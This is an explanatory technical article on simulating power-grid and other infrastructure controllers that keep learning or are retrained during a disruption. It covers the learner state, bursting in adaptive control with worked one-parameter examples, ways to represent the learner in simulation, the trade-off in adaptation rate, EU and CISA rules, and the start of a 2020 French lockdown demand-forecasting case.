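# Simulating controllers that keep learning or are retrained during a disruption

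## Which controllers change during a disruption

Power grids, water networks, traffic systems and financial markets all depend on automatic controllers, which are devices or programs that read measurements and issue commands. Engineers study how these systems fail by simulating them, usually treating each controller as a fixed rule. Some newer controllers, however, follow rules that machine learning produced and may keep changing. If a rule changes during a failure, a simulation that keeps it fixed can get the course of the event wrong.

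A controller could change during a disruption, as in this invented example from a regional grid. At 14:02 a high-voltage line sags into a tree and trips, meaning that its protection disconnects it. The power it carried moves to neighbouring lines, and voltages in one district fall. At 14:05 a communications fault cuts off data from the sensors at two substations, and the data system keeps repeating their last readings. A program in the control centre, which sets the voltage each power station should hold, retrains itself on the afternoon's data at 14:30 and again at 16:30. By the time service returns at 18:00, the program would respond to the 14:02 readings with different commands, and some of what it learned came from the repeated readings.

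The controlled system in this example is the grid, made up of lines, generators and loads whose behaviour somebody wants to keep within limits. The controller receives observations, such as voltages and line flows, and issues actions, such as a new voltage setting. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each action changes the grid, and the controller acts again on the new sensor readings, forming a feedback loop. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes such a loop for a research controller. A comparator computes the error, which is the gap between the grid's present state and the goal. If the error is zero, a gate selects "do nothing". Otherwise, a learned program picks an action, and the grid returns a new state.

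A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one causes more by overloading other components or giving them misleading information. On the invented afternoon, a neighbouring line that picks up the diverted power may overheat and trip too. Utilities design their grids to survive the loss of any single component and of some pairs, but larger losses can exceed this protection. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a local disturbance can spread to neighbouring areas and cause a wide-area blackout if it isn't controlled properly. To simulate this, an engineer removes the line from the grid equations, solves for the new voltages and flows, passes these to a model of each controller, applies the resulting commands, and solves again. The controller's design determines what can change inside it between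 passes.

### Five kinds of controller

Suppose a generator should hold the district's voltage at its nominal value, expressed as 1.00, and the sensor reads 0.98. A fixed rule might raise the generator's voltage setting by 1.25 times the shortfall, or 0.025 in this case. If the sensor read 0.96, the rule would raise the setting by 0.05. The command depends only on the reading, so the same reading produces the same command at 14:00 and at 18:00.

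Controllers that follow fixed rules can be elaborate. Automatic voltage control, which is widespread on large grids, works on three levels. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) gives their response times as several seconds for the regulators at each generator, several minutes for the zone around them, and 15 minutes to several hours for the calculation that sets targets across zones. The system updates its targets throughout the day using the same procedure. Human operators also follow preset rules for much of what they do in an emergency. Diao and Wang's team note that engineers typically decide the timing and size of manual actions in advance, by simulating the worst conditions they expect and writing the results into decision tables.

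An adaptive controller keeps the form of its rule and re-estimates a few numbers in it. The factor of 1.25 above comes from assuming that the district's voltage rises by 0.8 for each unit that the generator's setting rises (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25). After the line trips, the generator has less influence on the district. An adaptive controller compares its recent commands with the voltage changes that followed, and revises the 0.8 to, say, 0.5. It then responds to a reading of 0.98 by raising the setting by 0.04 instead of 0.025. The larger command is correct if the grid really has changed in this way. But a sensor that keeps repeating its last value also makes the voltage appear barely to respond to commands, and the controller then enlarges them needlessly.

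In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error instead of following a formula written by an engineer. It tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores each result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The designers of the 2019 voltage controller based the reward on whether each voltage fell in a normal zone (0.95 to 1.05), a violation zone on either side, or a collapse zone below 0.8 or above 1.25. They also averaged the reward over the number of attempts, so that fixing a problem in one action scored better than fixing it in four. Most agents learn in a simulator before anyone uses them. An agent that learns online also keeps learning in service, from each command and its result. If it issues a command every five minutes, it will issue 48 during a four-hour event and could update itself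 after each one. Online learning usually also involves exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that the current policy does not favour, and this is a further drawback during an emergency.

In batch retraining, engineers gather recent data, train a new version of the model away from the live system, perhaps test it, and then replace the old version. Between replacements, the controller runs as a snapshot, a copy of its parameters at one moment, and behaves exactly like a fixed rule. Each replacement changes the controller all at once, and the new version may differ greatly from the old one, particularly if the engineers trained several candidates and chose the one that scored best.

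The hardest case to recognise is a model that carries a memory but whose weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) never change in service. A recurrent network passes a running summary of past observations from each step to the next. A language model may receive the afternoon's event log along with the latest reading. Either can respond differently to the same reading of 0.98 at 14:00 and at 18:00, so a policy is frozen only if both its weights and its memory stay fixed throughout the event.

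Ordinary industrial controllers have memory too. Many add up past errors and act on the running total, so they also respond differently to the same reading at different times. The practical difference is that an engineer specified what the running total does, and simulators already carry it as a variable. In a trained network, the effect of memory was learned from training data, and it may be that nobody has checked how four hours of bad readings affect the network's output. Policies that can give different actions for the same observation at different times are called nonstationary, and the term covers controllers that use a running total as well as those that learn online. The next section explains what a simulation must store to reproduce each type.

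### A forecaster that issues no commands

Many learned models in infrastructure do not control anything directly. For example, a demand forecaster uses weather, time of day and recent consumption to predict demand, such as 940 megawatts at 17:00. A separate dispatch program uses that forecast to decide how much each generator should produce. It seems natural to classify the forecaster as data and the dispatch program as control.

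That classification fails once the forecaster retrains. Suppose that on the invented afternoon it retrains at 14:30 on readings from a district where many customers have lost power, and its forecast for 17:00 falls to 870 megawatts. The dispatch program has not changed, but it now schedules 70 megawatts less generation from the same weather and meter readings. The policy of the whole arrangement maps observations to a forecast and then to a generator schedule, so retraining the forecaster changed the policy. A workable test is to hold every observation fixed, swap the old forecaster for the new one and see whether any command differs. If one does, the forecaster is part of the controller, even if the organisation chart lists it separately.

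A model that only feeds a monthly report fails this test and can stay outside. A model that advises an operator falls somewhere between, depending on how often the operator follows the advice and how much time there is to question it. Such models are not hypothetical. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, lists models that predict the behaviour of grid frequency among the features that vendors now build into their devices. (Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.)

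### What is in service and what remains a proposal

The 2019 voltage controller, Grid Mind, was designed at the North American research arm of State Grid, China's largest utility, to keep learning after installation. The agent trains offline on large numbers of simulations and historical events. In service, when the measurements look abnormal, it suggests an action and predicts the result. Human operators verify the action before anyone carries it out. The agent then receives the grid's new state and a reward, and updates its memory with the new relation between state, action and reward. The process repeats as the agent "keeps learning and improving its performance over time".

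The experiments were much narrower than the design. Diao and colleagues used a standard test model with 14 connection points, or buses, and five generators. In one run, they varied each load at random between 80 and 120 percent of its normal value across 10,000 cases. In another, they also took one line out of service in each case, drawn from a list of four. After several hundred cases, the agent could fix most of the voltage problems in fewer than two actions. They then tested a trained agent on 10,000 new cases with almost no exploration. Its reward still dropped suddenly once, around case 4,100, which they traced to a single random action. An operator checking each suggestion might well have caught that action.

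None of these runs contained a cascade. Each case was a separate snapshot of a grid in steady operation, without the fast swings that follow a fault. *Grid Mind*, the slides in which Shi and Wang (2019) presented the project, lists the fast dynamics of the August 2003 North American blackout among the problems to solve, but the tests did not cover them.

A successor soon reached a real control centre. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* that they installed a prototype at State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. It covers the grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, 12 generators and about 100 lines. Every five minutes the prototype takes a record of the grid's state from the centre's main software and returns voltage settings in under 20 milliseconds. The team collected 7,249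 records over six weeks and counted valid controls in 99.41 percent of them. Of the 1,019 records with a voltage outside its limits, the agent brought the voltage within limits in 1,014 and improved it in the other five.

Those figures are strong, but the team probably tested most of the commands in a power-flow program, which calculates the voltages that a given set of commands would produce, rather than on the generators. The team calls the work numerical simulation in a real-time operating environment, and direct control of equipment was then a pilot project in a small zone. The team also apparently added two further copies of the data before dividing the records at random into training and test sets. If so, most test records had a duplicate in the training set, and the test results show little about how the agent would perform in conditions it had never encountered.

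This is still the clearest public account of a grid agent that changes after installation, and the agent learns in batches. The team ran three training processes in parallel and updated them twice a week. One continued training the best earlier model on current data, and the other two trained offline. The team deployed the model that performed best. Even the process the team calls online took its rewards from the power-flow program, so the agent learned from recorded grid states and the calculated consequences of its actions.

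With two updates a week, the average gap is 84 hours, so a four-hour disruption that begins at a random time has about a 5 percent chance of including an update. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies* describes a similar system in a provincial control centre in East China and, based on that experience, recommends updating the training daily, which raises the chance to about 17 percent. The article was published in January 2025, but its dated records come from January to July 2020, so it is thin evidence about current practice. In that system, a power-flow program checks each action before anyone implements it, and the tests added the agent's commands to the existing automatic control. A batch-retrained controller therefore changes during a disruption mostly by coincidence, unless someone has set retraining to start when performance drops, which a disruption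 is likely to cause. The two updates in the invented afternoon would require such a trigger or a schedule much faster than daily.

An update that takes effect during the event may also have been trained on little data from it. Both Chinese teams train on records for which the power-flow calculation converges, meaning that it finds a consistent set of voltages and flows, and the East China procedure abandons any case that fails. These calculations tend to fail when a grid is close to collapse or when its data contradict one another, so the filter removes some bad data but also some of the conditions that an emergency controller would most need to learn. By contrast, disturbances would make up a large share of the training data for the research controller with the "do nothing" gate, because it stores experience while the learned program is in charge, which is when something is already wrong.

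The evidence for grid controllers that learn continuously from live operation consists of designs. A US patent, *Power Grid Reactive Voltage Control Method Based on Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), includes a "continuous online learning module", but a patent does not show that any utility uses the design. Later research gives no sign that utilities have moved beyond designs. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of simulated tasks that researchers built with the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, starts from the finding that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty and hard physical limits of real grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes deployment as still limited by strict safety requirements, brittleness under rare disturbances and poor performance on grid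 layouts that the agent has not seen. It proposes placing a fixed safety filter between the learned policy and the grid, which simulates each action a short way ahead and blocks the unsafe ones.

Some local controllers already run learned models. CISA and its partners mention industrial controllers that run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting anomalies, balancing load and holding a known safe state. They describe these models as pre-trained, so the models belong with the fixed rules until someone replaces them. The agencies also expect devices that modify control by themselves, but describe these as still emerging.

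None of the sources reviewed here documents a controller retraining during a grid emergency. The Jiangsu and East China accounts describe routine update schedules and report no update during a major disturbance. Such updates may still have happened, since utilities publish little about their control-room software and a scheduled update could fall during an event without anyone mentioning it. Without a documented case, claims about learning during a cascade have to rely on simulation and on evidence from other fields.

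### Rules for systems that learn after deployment

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, in themselves or in their surroundings. If a system continues to learn once on the market or in service, its provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs of later operations, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable countermeasures. The Act therefore permits online learning in a grid controller and makes the provider responsible for any resulting feedback. It sets no limit on how fast such a system may learn and has no separate provision for learning during an emergency.

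The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist a human or work together with one, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to extend the framework to the separate branches of aviation. Supervised and unsupervised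 learning are ways a model learns from data, so covering them doesn't establish whether a model may keep learning in service. EASA has also put out for comment a further issue of its technical guidance, which covers reinforcement learning. An agent can finish its reinforcement learning in a simulator and be submitted for certification as a frozen policy, so this coverage doesn't by itself mean that aircraft systems may learn in flight.

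The CISA guidance of December 2025 is the most specific about operations but the least binding, because it is entirely voluntary. It advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is "actively updating control logic", it recommends requiring a human to step in at certain safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state. It also advises operators to define in advance the performance level below which a plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. Among the effects of unreliable AI, it lists a higher risk of cascading failure because actions are more tightly coupled.

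The guidance makes two recommendations about retraining that can conflict during a disruption. It recommends continuously updating models with new operational data as part of the remedy for model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when live data stop resembling the training data. It also recommends validating models in a simulated environment before deployment. An operator can do both on an ordinary day. At 14:30 on the invented afternoon, however, the newest data are the least trustworthy of the year and there is no time for proper validation. The guidance leaves the operator to decide whether the scheduled retraining should go ahead.

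## Treating the learner as part of the simulated system

A grid simulator advances in time steps and repeats the same short calculation at each one. Let x be the state of the physical system, meaning every voltage, flow, switch position and protection timer. Let u be the controller's command, and w everything that arrives from outside, such as demand, weather and falling trees. The next state, x′, follows from the grid equations f:

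x′ = f(x, u, w)

The controller doesn't receive x itself. It receives the quantities that have sensors, h(x), plus an error e, which covers noise, delays and the repeated readings of a dead link:

y = h(x) + e

It then issues a command according to its policy π, whose parameters θ are the numbers that training sets:

u = π(y; θ)

These three lines are enough for a frozen policy. A learning controller needs one more. Its learner state, L, is everything that determines its future updates, including θ and any stored data. The update rule G turns the learner state and the newest data into the next learner state:

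L′ = G(L, y, u)

Rewards and labels, where the learner uses them, count as part of y.

This controller looks nonstationary to someone who tracks only x. In the earlier grid example, the same reading of 0.98 produced a larger correction once the controller had lowered its estimate of the generator's influence. Recording the estimate alongside the reading removes the inconsistency, because the command is always the shortfall divided by the estimate. The pair (x, L) is the joint state of the grid and the learner. One fixed rule computes the next joint state from the current joint state, the outside inputs and the sensor errors.

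Control engineers have treated the learner as part of the system for decades. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes an adaptive regulator as two loops, an inner one with the process and an ordinary controller, and an outer one that estimates the process and adjusts the controller. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, draw the adjustable parameters in the same block diagram as the plant, as the outputs of integrators, so a simulator can step them forward like any other state variable. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the theory in its most general form, where both the command and the parameters can depend on the entire past. The learner state makes this manageable because it keeps only the part of the past that can still affect the future.

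The update rule has to include any procedure that selects which version goes into service. A model of the Jiangsu controller, for example, has to include all three candidates and the test that ranked them. If an engineer picks the version by judgement instead, the choice is an outside input, so it belongs in w.

### What a saved run must contain

Suppose an engineer stops a simulation at 14:30, saves it, restarts it from the file and compares the result with a run that never stopped. The two should match exactly. For a learning controller, they will match only if the file contains:

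- the physical state, including timers and the running totals inside ordinary controllers;
- the policy's parameters, and those of any newer version that has finished training but is not yet in service;
- the stored data that the next update will use, bad readings included;
- the optimizer variables, which are numbers that a training algorithm carries from one update to the next, such as step sizes and averages of past corrections;
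- the memory that the policy consults when it acts;
- the current position of every random number generator, since a seed alone is enough only for a run that starts from the beginning;
- messages still in transit, the time of the next update and any condition that would trigger one early.

A controller restored from its parameters alone issues the right command at first but goes wrong at the next update. Recursive least squares, a standard method for estimating parameters from a stream of readings, stores a matrix of gains along with the estimates. The gains shrink as data accumulate, so later readings move the estimates less. With a single parameter, readings of size 1 and a starting gain of 1, the gain after 99 readings is 1/100. If an engineer restores the estimate but resets the gain to 1, the next surprising reading will move the estimate tens of times too far.

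The file should include the controller's memory even when the weights never change. A recurrent network that restarts at 14:30 with a blank summary of past inputs is a different controller from the one that has been running since noon. For a language model that receives the event log, the learner state includes the exact text of the log and the rule for dropping old entries when the log exceeds the model's input limit. If the file leaves these out, the restored model may act at 14:31 as though the line had never tripped.

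### A learner with one parameter

The smallest useful example comes from Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides. A process has one output, y, which the controller should hold at a target y0. The true process is

y′ = θ0·y + a + u

where θ0 is a constant that the controller doesn't know and a is a steady push that its model leaves out. The model is y′ = θ̂·y + u, with θ̂ the current estimate of θ0. The controller issues u = −θ̂·y + y0, which would put the next output exactly on target if the model were right. Substituting this command into the true process gives

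y′ = (θ0 − θ̂)·y + a + y0

After each step, the estimator compares the new output with the target and corrects θ̂:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + γ·y·(y′ − y0) / (α + y²)

The adaptation rate γ sets how far each update moves the parameter estimate toward the value that fits the newest data. Dividing by α + y² keeps a large output from producing a huge correction. Engineers call an estimator that includes this division "normalized". The joint state is the pair (y, θ̂).

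Åström uses θ0 = 1.5, y0 = 1 and α = γ = 0.1. With no push (a = 0), the estimate θ̂ settles at the true value of 1.5 and the output at 1. With a push, the estimator has only one number to adjust, so the effect of the push ends up in θ̂. The updates stop only when the output is on target, which requires θ̂ = θ0 + a/y0. The error in θ̂ shows up only when something disturbs the output. With θ̂ held at this value, each step multiplies the deviation by θ0 − θ̂ = −a/y0, so the controller overcorrects and the output alternates above and below the target.

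Whether the learning system stays at this equilibrium depends on how small deviations in y and θ̂ evolve together. Write g for γy0²/(α + y0²). To first order, one step multiplies the pair of deviations by the matrix

| | from y | from θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| to y′ | −a/y0 | −y0 |
| to θ̂′ | −γa/(α + y0²) | 1 − g |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink along two particular directions, and the equilibrium is stable if both lie between −1 and 1. They are the roots of

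p(λ) = λ² − (1 − g − a/y0)·λ − a/y0

For a positive push, p(0) is −a/y0, which is negative, and p(1) is g, which is positive. One root therefore lies between 0 and 1. The other is negative, and it stays above −1 only if p(−1) = 2 − g − 2a/y0 is positive. The condition for stability is therefore

a/y0 < 1 − γy0² / (2(α + y0²))

With Åström's values, g is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and the limit on a is about 0.955.

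Åström's slides use a = 0.9 for the stable case and give no value for the unstable one. The figures below for a = 1.1 and all the step-by-step runs are calculated here from his equations.

| Controller | Output when a = 0.9 | Output when a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at θ̂ = 1.5 | settles at 1.9 | settles at 2.1 |
| Frozen at θ̂ = 2.4 | settles at 1.0 | settles at 1.11 |
| Frozen at θ̂ = 2.6 | diverges by 10% a step | diverges by 10% a step |
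| Learning, started very near its equilibrium | returns to 1.0 | alternates between 0.04 and 2.06 |

At a = 0.9, learning works as intended. The equilibrium is at θ̂ = 2.4, with eigenvalues of about 0.95 and −0.94, and small deviations halve roughly every 14 steps. A controller that starts with θ̂ = 1.5 and an output of 1.9 gradually removes its error, which would persist if the same policy were frozen.

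At a = 1.1, the equilibrium moves to θ̂ = 2.6, and its eigenvalues are about −1.15 and 0.96. If the output starts one percent high, at 1.01, the deviation changes sign at each step and grows, slowly at first. The output is 1.04 after 10 steps and 1.16 after 20. After 31 steps the output is negative, and it then swings between −0.29 and 2.39. The large swings push θ̂ down from a peak of 2.77 to 2.24, where the loop is stable again, and the swings shrink. The output then settles into a permanent alternation between about 0.04 and 2.06 instead of returning to 1, while θ̂ moves between 2.45 and 2.50.

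Espana and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed almost the same loop and found that its behaviour depends on the ratio of target to push. For a ratio between 0 and 1, they proved that a two-step cycle exists when the push is small, and conjectured that bursts gradually fade into it. The ratio here is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and the calculated run ends in such a cycle. When the target and the push are in opposite directions, they expected the bursting to continue indefinitely in some cases and showed that some runs grow without limit.

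There is also a narrow range of a in which the system is unstable only because the controller keeps learning. At a = 0.97, deviations shrink by 3 percent a step if the policy is frozen at the learned equilibrium, but grow by about 1.6 percent a step if the update rule is running. An engineer who tested only the frozen policy would approve a controller that fails in service. Disturbances that a controller's model omits can destabilise much larger adaptive systems, and later sections return to them.

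The eigenvalues describe only small deviations, so a larger shock can prevent recovery even in the stable case. At a = 0.9, the learning system recovers if a shock lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, but never recovers if the shock lowers it to 0.5. In the second case, the swings grow until the output alternates between about 0.06 and 1.84. A policy frozen at 2.4 would have recovered from either shock. Espana and Praly conjectured that every run returns to the target when the target exceeds the push, but they assumed a small push, and 0.9 is not small against a target of 1. One brief shock can therefore determine whether a run ends in lasting success or failure, even when the push, update rule and starting estimate are the same.

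### How a quiet period ends in a burst

A burst is a sudden large excursion of an adaptive system after a long quiet period. In the run at a = 1.1, the quiet period is the time a small deviation takes to grow. Making the first nudge ten times smaller delays the burst by about 17 steps but doesn't prevent it.

In most accounts of bursting, the parameters also move during the quiet period. Espana and Praly divide the cycle into stages. The parameter first drifts slowly through values at which the loop is stable, while the output stays close to what a frozen policy would produce at the current parameter. Once the parameter crosses into unstable values, the output grows explosively. The large output then dominates the updates and drives the parameter back, after which the output shrinks quickly and the drift can begin again. The drift may take far longer than the other stages combined. An engineer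 who compared a snapshot with the live controller for a few steps during the drift would find them nearly identical.

The drift can go unnoticed because steady operation provides little information about a system. A controller that holds a voltage at 1.00 all day collects thousands of readings of 1.00, and many parameter values fit them equally well. Such data lack persistent excitation, meaning that the signals don't vary enough to pin down every parameter. Disturbances can then shift the parameter estimates in directions that the data don't constrain. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* explains the recovery in the same terms. When an estimate reaches a value that makes the loop oscillate, the oscillation supplies varied data, the estimator corrects the estimate, and the loop settles until the next disturbance.

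In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proved for a wide class of estimators that arbitrarily small disturbances can produce bursts if nothing guarantees varied data. He also proved that the worst-case error depends on how far the parameters can move and on the size of the input. He then simulated a control loop in which 85 time units of weak reference signal and small disturbance alternated with 15 units of strong signal and no disturbance. During the long phase, the disturbance acted like an extra feedback path, and the estimator adjusted the controller to suit it. The adjusted controller was unstable without the disturbance, so the bursts came at the start of each short phase, just after the disturbance stopped. If a grid controller behaved this way, a simulation that ended when service returned at 18:00 would miss the burst.

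In an adaptive loop, sensor noise affects the controller's parameters as well as its readings, so the strength of its response fluctuates at random. Åström's slides model this as a single quantity that returns toward zero at a rate disturbed by noise. The quantity usually stays near zero but occasionally makes large excursions. If the noise in the rate is strong enough, the variance becomes infinite, so the spread of simulated outcomes keeps widening as an engineer adds runs.

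These results concern small linear systems, whereas grid agents are neural networks. The closest evidence on networks among these sources is *Intrinsic adaptation in autonomous recurrent neural networks* (2011), in which each simulated neuron adjusted its own gain to keep its average activity at a target. The gains rose steadily while activity stayed nearly constant. Once enough of them passed a critical value, the whole network became chaotic, activity exceeded the target, and the gains fell back. Cutting the learning rates by several orders of magnitude did not remove the bursts. That network controlled no plant and didn't learn the way grid agents do, so it shows only that bursting can occur outside linear controllers. The reason to expect bursting in a grid agent is the mechanism, which requires an update rule that keeps moving parameters while performance looks acceptable and a region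 of parameter values in which the loop is unstable. An agent that learns online could meet both conditions. So could one that a team retrains twice a week, but it would enter the unstable region in a single replacement instead of drifting there gradually.

### Four ways to represent the learner

Running one snapshot of the controller for the whole event takes the least computation. This is exact if no update takes effect during the event and the simulator still carries any memory the policy uses. For example, a controller that changes twice a week will not change during most four-hour disruptions. A single snapshot is also exact for a common industrial practice that Åström described in the 1980s, in which engineers switch adaptation on, wait until the controller performs well, and then disconnect it and leave the parameters fixed.

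When a controller learns during the event, the measured effect of learning depends on which frozen snapshot the engineer compares it with. The amplification ratio is the learning system's loss divided by the frozen policy's loss, so it is above 1 when learning makes an event worse. In the one-parameter example with a = 1.1, loss is the average distance from the target after the runs have settled, and the learning system's loss is about 1.01. The ratio is 0.9 against the policy frozen at 1.5, so learning appears to help slightly, but it is nearly 10 against the policy frozen at 2.4. Against the policy frozen at 2.6, which diverges, the ratio falls toward zero. A single ratio therefore means little unless the snapshot is the one that was in service when the event began.

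A scripted sequence swaps snapshots at set times. For the invented afternoon, the simulator would run the morning's version until 14:30, the next until 16:30, and the last until the end. This is a good way to reconstruct a real event if the utility kept its logs and old models, and it doesn't require the training code or data. Åström described a related design, a lookup table in which the controller stores the parameters that worked under each operating condition and loads them when the condition returns. A simulator can represent that table exactly, but only until an operator orders a new tuning.

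The script is unreliable for simulating what would have happened if events had gone differently. Suppose the simulated operator disconnects some customers at 14:20 and the real operator did not. The readings between 14:20 and 14:30 change, so the version that enters service at 14:30 should change too, but the script still supplies the recorded one. In the one-parameter example, a script recorded from an undisturbed run at a = 0.9 holds θ̂ at 2.4. If an engineer replays it in a run where a shock drops the output to 0.5, the output returns to within 0.05 of the target after 22 steps. The real learner would have ended in permanent alternation.

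Making the parameter a variable doesn't by itself avoid this problem. *Chaos suppression via adaptive feedback control of intermittency* (2026) makes a control parameter part of the simulated dynamics, but a separate reference equation sets the parameter's path in advance. This is useful for stabilising an erratic system, but as a model of a learner it would be closer to a script, since a learner's parameters have to depend on the data it receives.

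A snapshot that performs well in the loop where its data came from may perform badly in a simulated loop that has already taken a different course. One reason, listed among the known difficulties of adaptive control in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005), is that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A change of controller that is an improvement according to the model can therefore make the real system unstable.

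An ensemble of snapshots is a set of plausible policies that the simulator runs separately through the same event. Each policy may have a probability attached. This approach suits the common case where a grid operator does not know which version of a controller is in service, perhaps because it is on a neighbour's network or its vendor reveals little. The spread of results shows how much the version matters. If every policy in the ensemble handles the event, the operator has learned something useful without knowing which one is in service.

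The ensemble misses the effect of the event on the policy. As an invented example, suppose that half of all storms are mild and half severe, and that a learner ends up with a cautious policy after a mild start and an aggressive one after a severe start. Suppose also that the aggressive policy causes a second line to trip only if the storm is severe. The second trip then happens in half of all storms. An ensemble that draws the two policies at random, independently of the storm, pairs the aggressive policy with a severe storm only a quarter of the time, so it estimates half the true risk. Adding more snapshots does not correct the error, because the ensemble still ignores the link between the path and the policy. The ensemble can also miss outcomes altogether. At a = 1.1, a frozen policy in the one-parameter example either settles at a steady output or diverges, except at exactly θ̂ = 2.5,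 where it alternates forever at its starting amplitude. No reasonable ensemble would reveal the learner's alternation between 0.04 and 2.06.

In Tsakalis's simulations, the order of events affected what a learner retained. One of his estimators keeps a region of parameter values consistent with all measurements so far, without discounting old ones. He ran it with the strong and weak phases in both orders. Long-run tracking was about the same, but the final region was much larger in the run that avoided a big early burst, because that run supplied less information. The two controllers would enter the next event with different limits on how far their parameters could move, even though their recent performance would not distinguish them.

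Running the learner's update rule inside the simulation preserves the way its policy depends on the path of the disruption. The simulator tracks the joint state of the grid and the learner, passes each corrupted or delayed reading to the learner, and runs updates when the real system would. This requires the training code, the stored data and the full learner state, which a vendor may not release. It also takes more computing, since every simulated event contains its own training runs. If the simulated readings are cleaner than those from the real grid, the learner trains on unrealistic data. Errors that would only make the results less accurate for a frozen policy can therefore change the policy itself.

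A single run with the update rule on is also a poor forecast. Espana and Praly argue that near the boundary of stability, runs with almost the same starting state can end very differently, and the one-parameter example behaves this way when its single shock is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The remedy is to run an ensemble of complete learner states, each with its update rule on. The spread of starting states represents uncertainty about what was in service at 14:02, and the updates represent how it changed during the afternoon. Because rare bursts can dominate an average, the share of runs that cross a damaging limit is probably more reliable than the mean loss.

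## How fast a controller adapts to a changed system

Learning during a disruption can help because the disruption changes the system under control. In the earlier grid example, the line trip reduced the generator's influence on the district's voltage from 0.8 to 0.5. A frozen rule that still multiplies the shortfall by 1.25 then removes only 62.5 percent of it with each command, so it needs several commands to make a correction that previously took one. The voltage still recovers, but more slowly. An increase in influence is dangerous. If the influence rose to 1.8, the first command would turn a shortfall of 0.02 into an excess of 0.025, the next would turn that into a larger shortfall, and the swings would keep growing.

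A controller that learned the new number would again remove the shortfall in one command. How soon it learns depends on how far each update moves its estimate and how many updates fit into the time available.

### Lag and noise

Suppose that each update brings a measurement z of the quantity the controller needs. The measurement equals the true value θ* plus a random error ε with variance σ². The controller moves its estimate θ part of the way toward the measurement:

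θ′ = θ + η(z − θ)

The adaptation rate η lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting θ* from both sides gives the rule for the estimate's error, d = θ − θ*:

d′ = (1 − η)d + ηε

Each update therefore multiplies the old error by 1 − η and adds a little new noise. If the true value jumps once, a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the jump is still unlearned after n updates. The noise settles at a variance V that each update leaves unchanged, so V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives

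V = σ²η / (2 − η)

A small η keeps the noise low but learns slowly, and a large η does the reverse.

| | η = 0.05 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a jump unlearned after 10 updates | 60% | 0.1% |
| Lasting noise in the estimate (standard deviation) | 0.16σ | 0.58σ |
| Updates needed to learn 90% of a jump | 45 | 4 |

In the grid example, the true value falls from 0.8 to 0.5. After ten updates, the slow learner's estimate averages about 0.68 and the fast learner's averages 0.50. If σ is 0.1, the rate that minimises the expected squared error after ten updates is about 0.26. If the controller gets only three updates, the best rate is about 0.55. An engineer therefore needs some idea of how long the event will last and how large the change will be to choose a good rate.

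A cascade may also keep changing the true value as more lines trip. If the true value moves by v at every update, the estimate eventually trails it by v/η, so halving the adaptation rate η doubles the lag. The noise formula also assumes that errors are independent between updates. A dead link that repeats one reading produces correlated errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

One way to relax the trade-off is to vary η during the event, setting it high just after a change and low once the estimate has settled. A natural experiment in France in 2020 shows how much this can help.

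### Forecasting French demand during the 2020 lockdown

France began a national lockdown at midday on 17 March 2020. Electricity demand fell, and the daily pattern on working days began to resemble a Saturday's. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) compared several ways of updating the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, used as its main forecasting tool.

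That model is additive, so it predicts demand as a sum of separate effects, some of which are smooth curves fitted to past data. The inputs include the type of day, the time of year, the temperature, and the demand one day and one week earlier. The team trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019, so each of the 48 models received one new reading a day.

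Their first approach froze the fitted effects and multiplied each by a coefficient that could change daily. This left about ten numbers to adapt, few enough to learn quickly. It updated them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The filter keeps an estimate of how uncertain the coefficients are and changes them more when that uncertainty is large. With one coefficient and inputs of size 1, it moves the coefficient by a fraction P/(P + 1) of the prediction error, where P is the uncertainty in units of the noise variance, and this fraction plays the same role as η.

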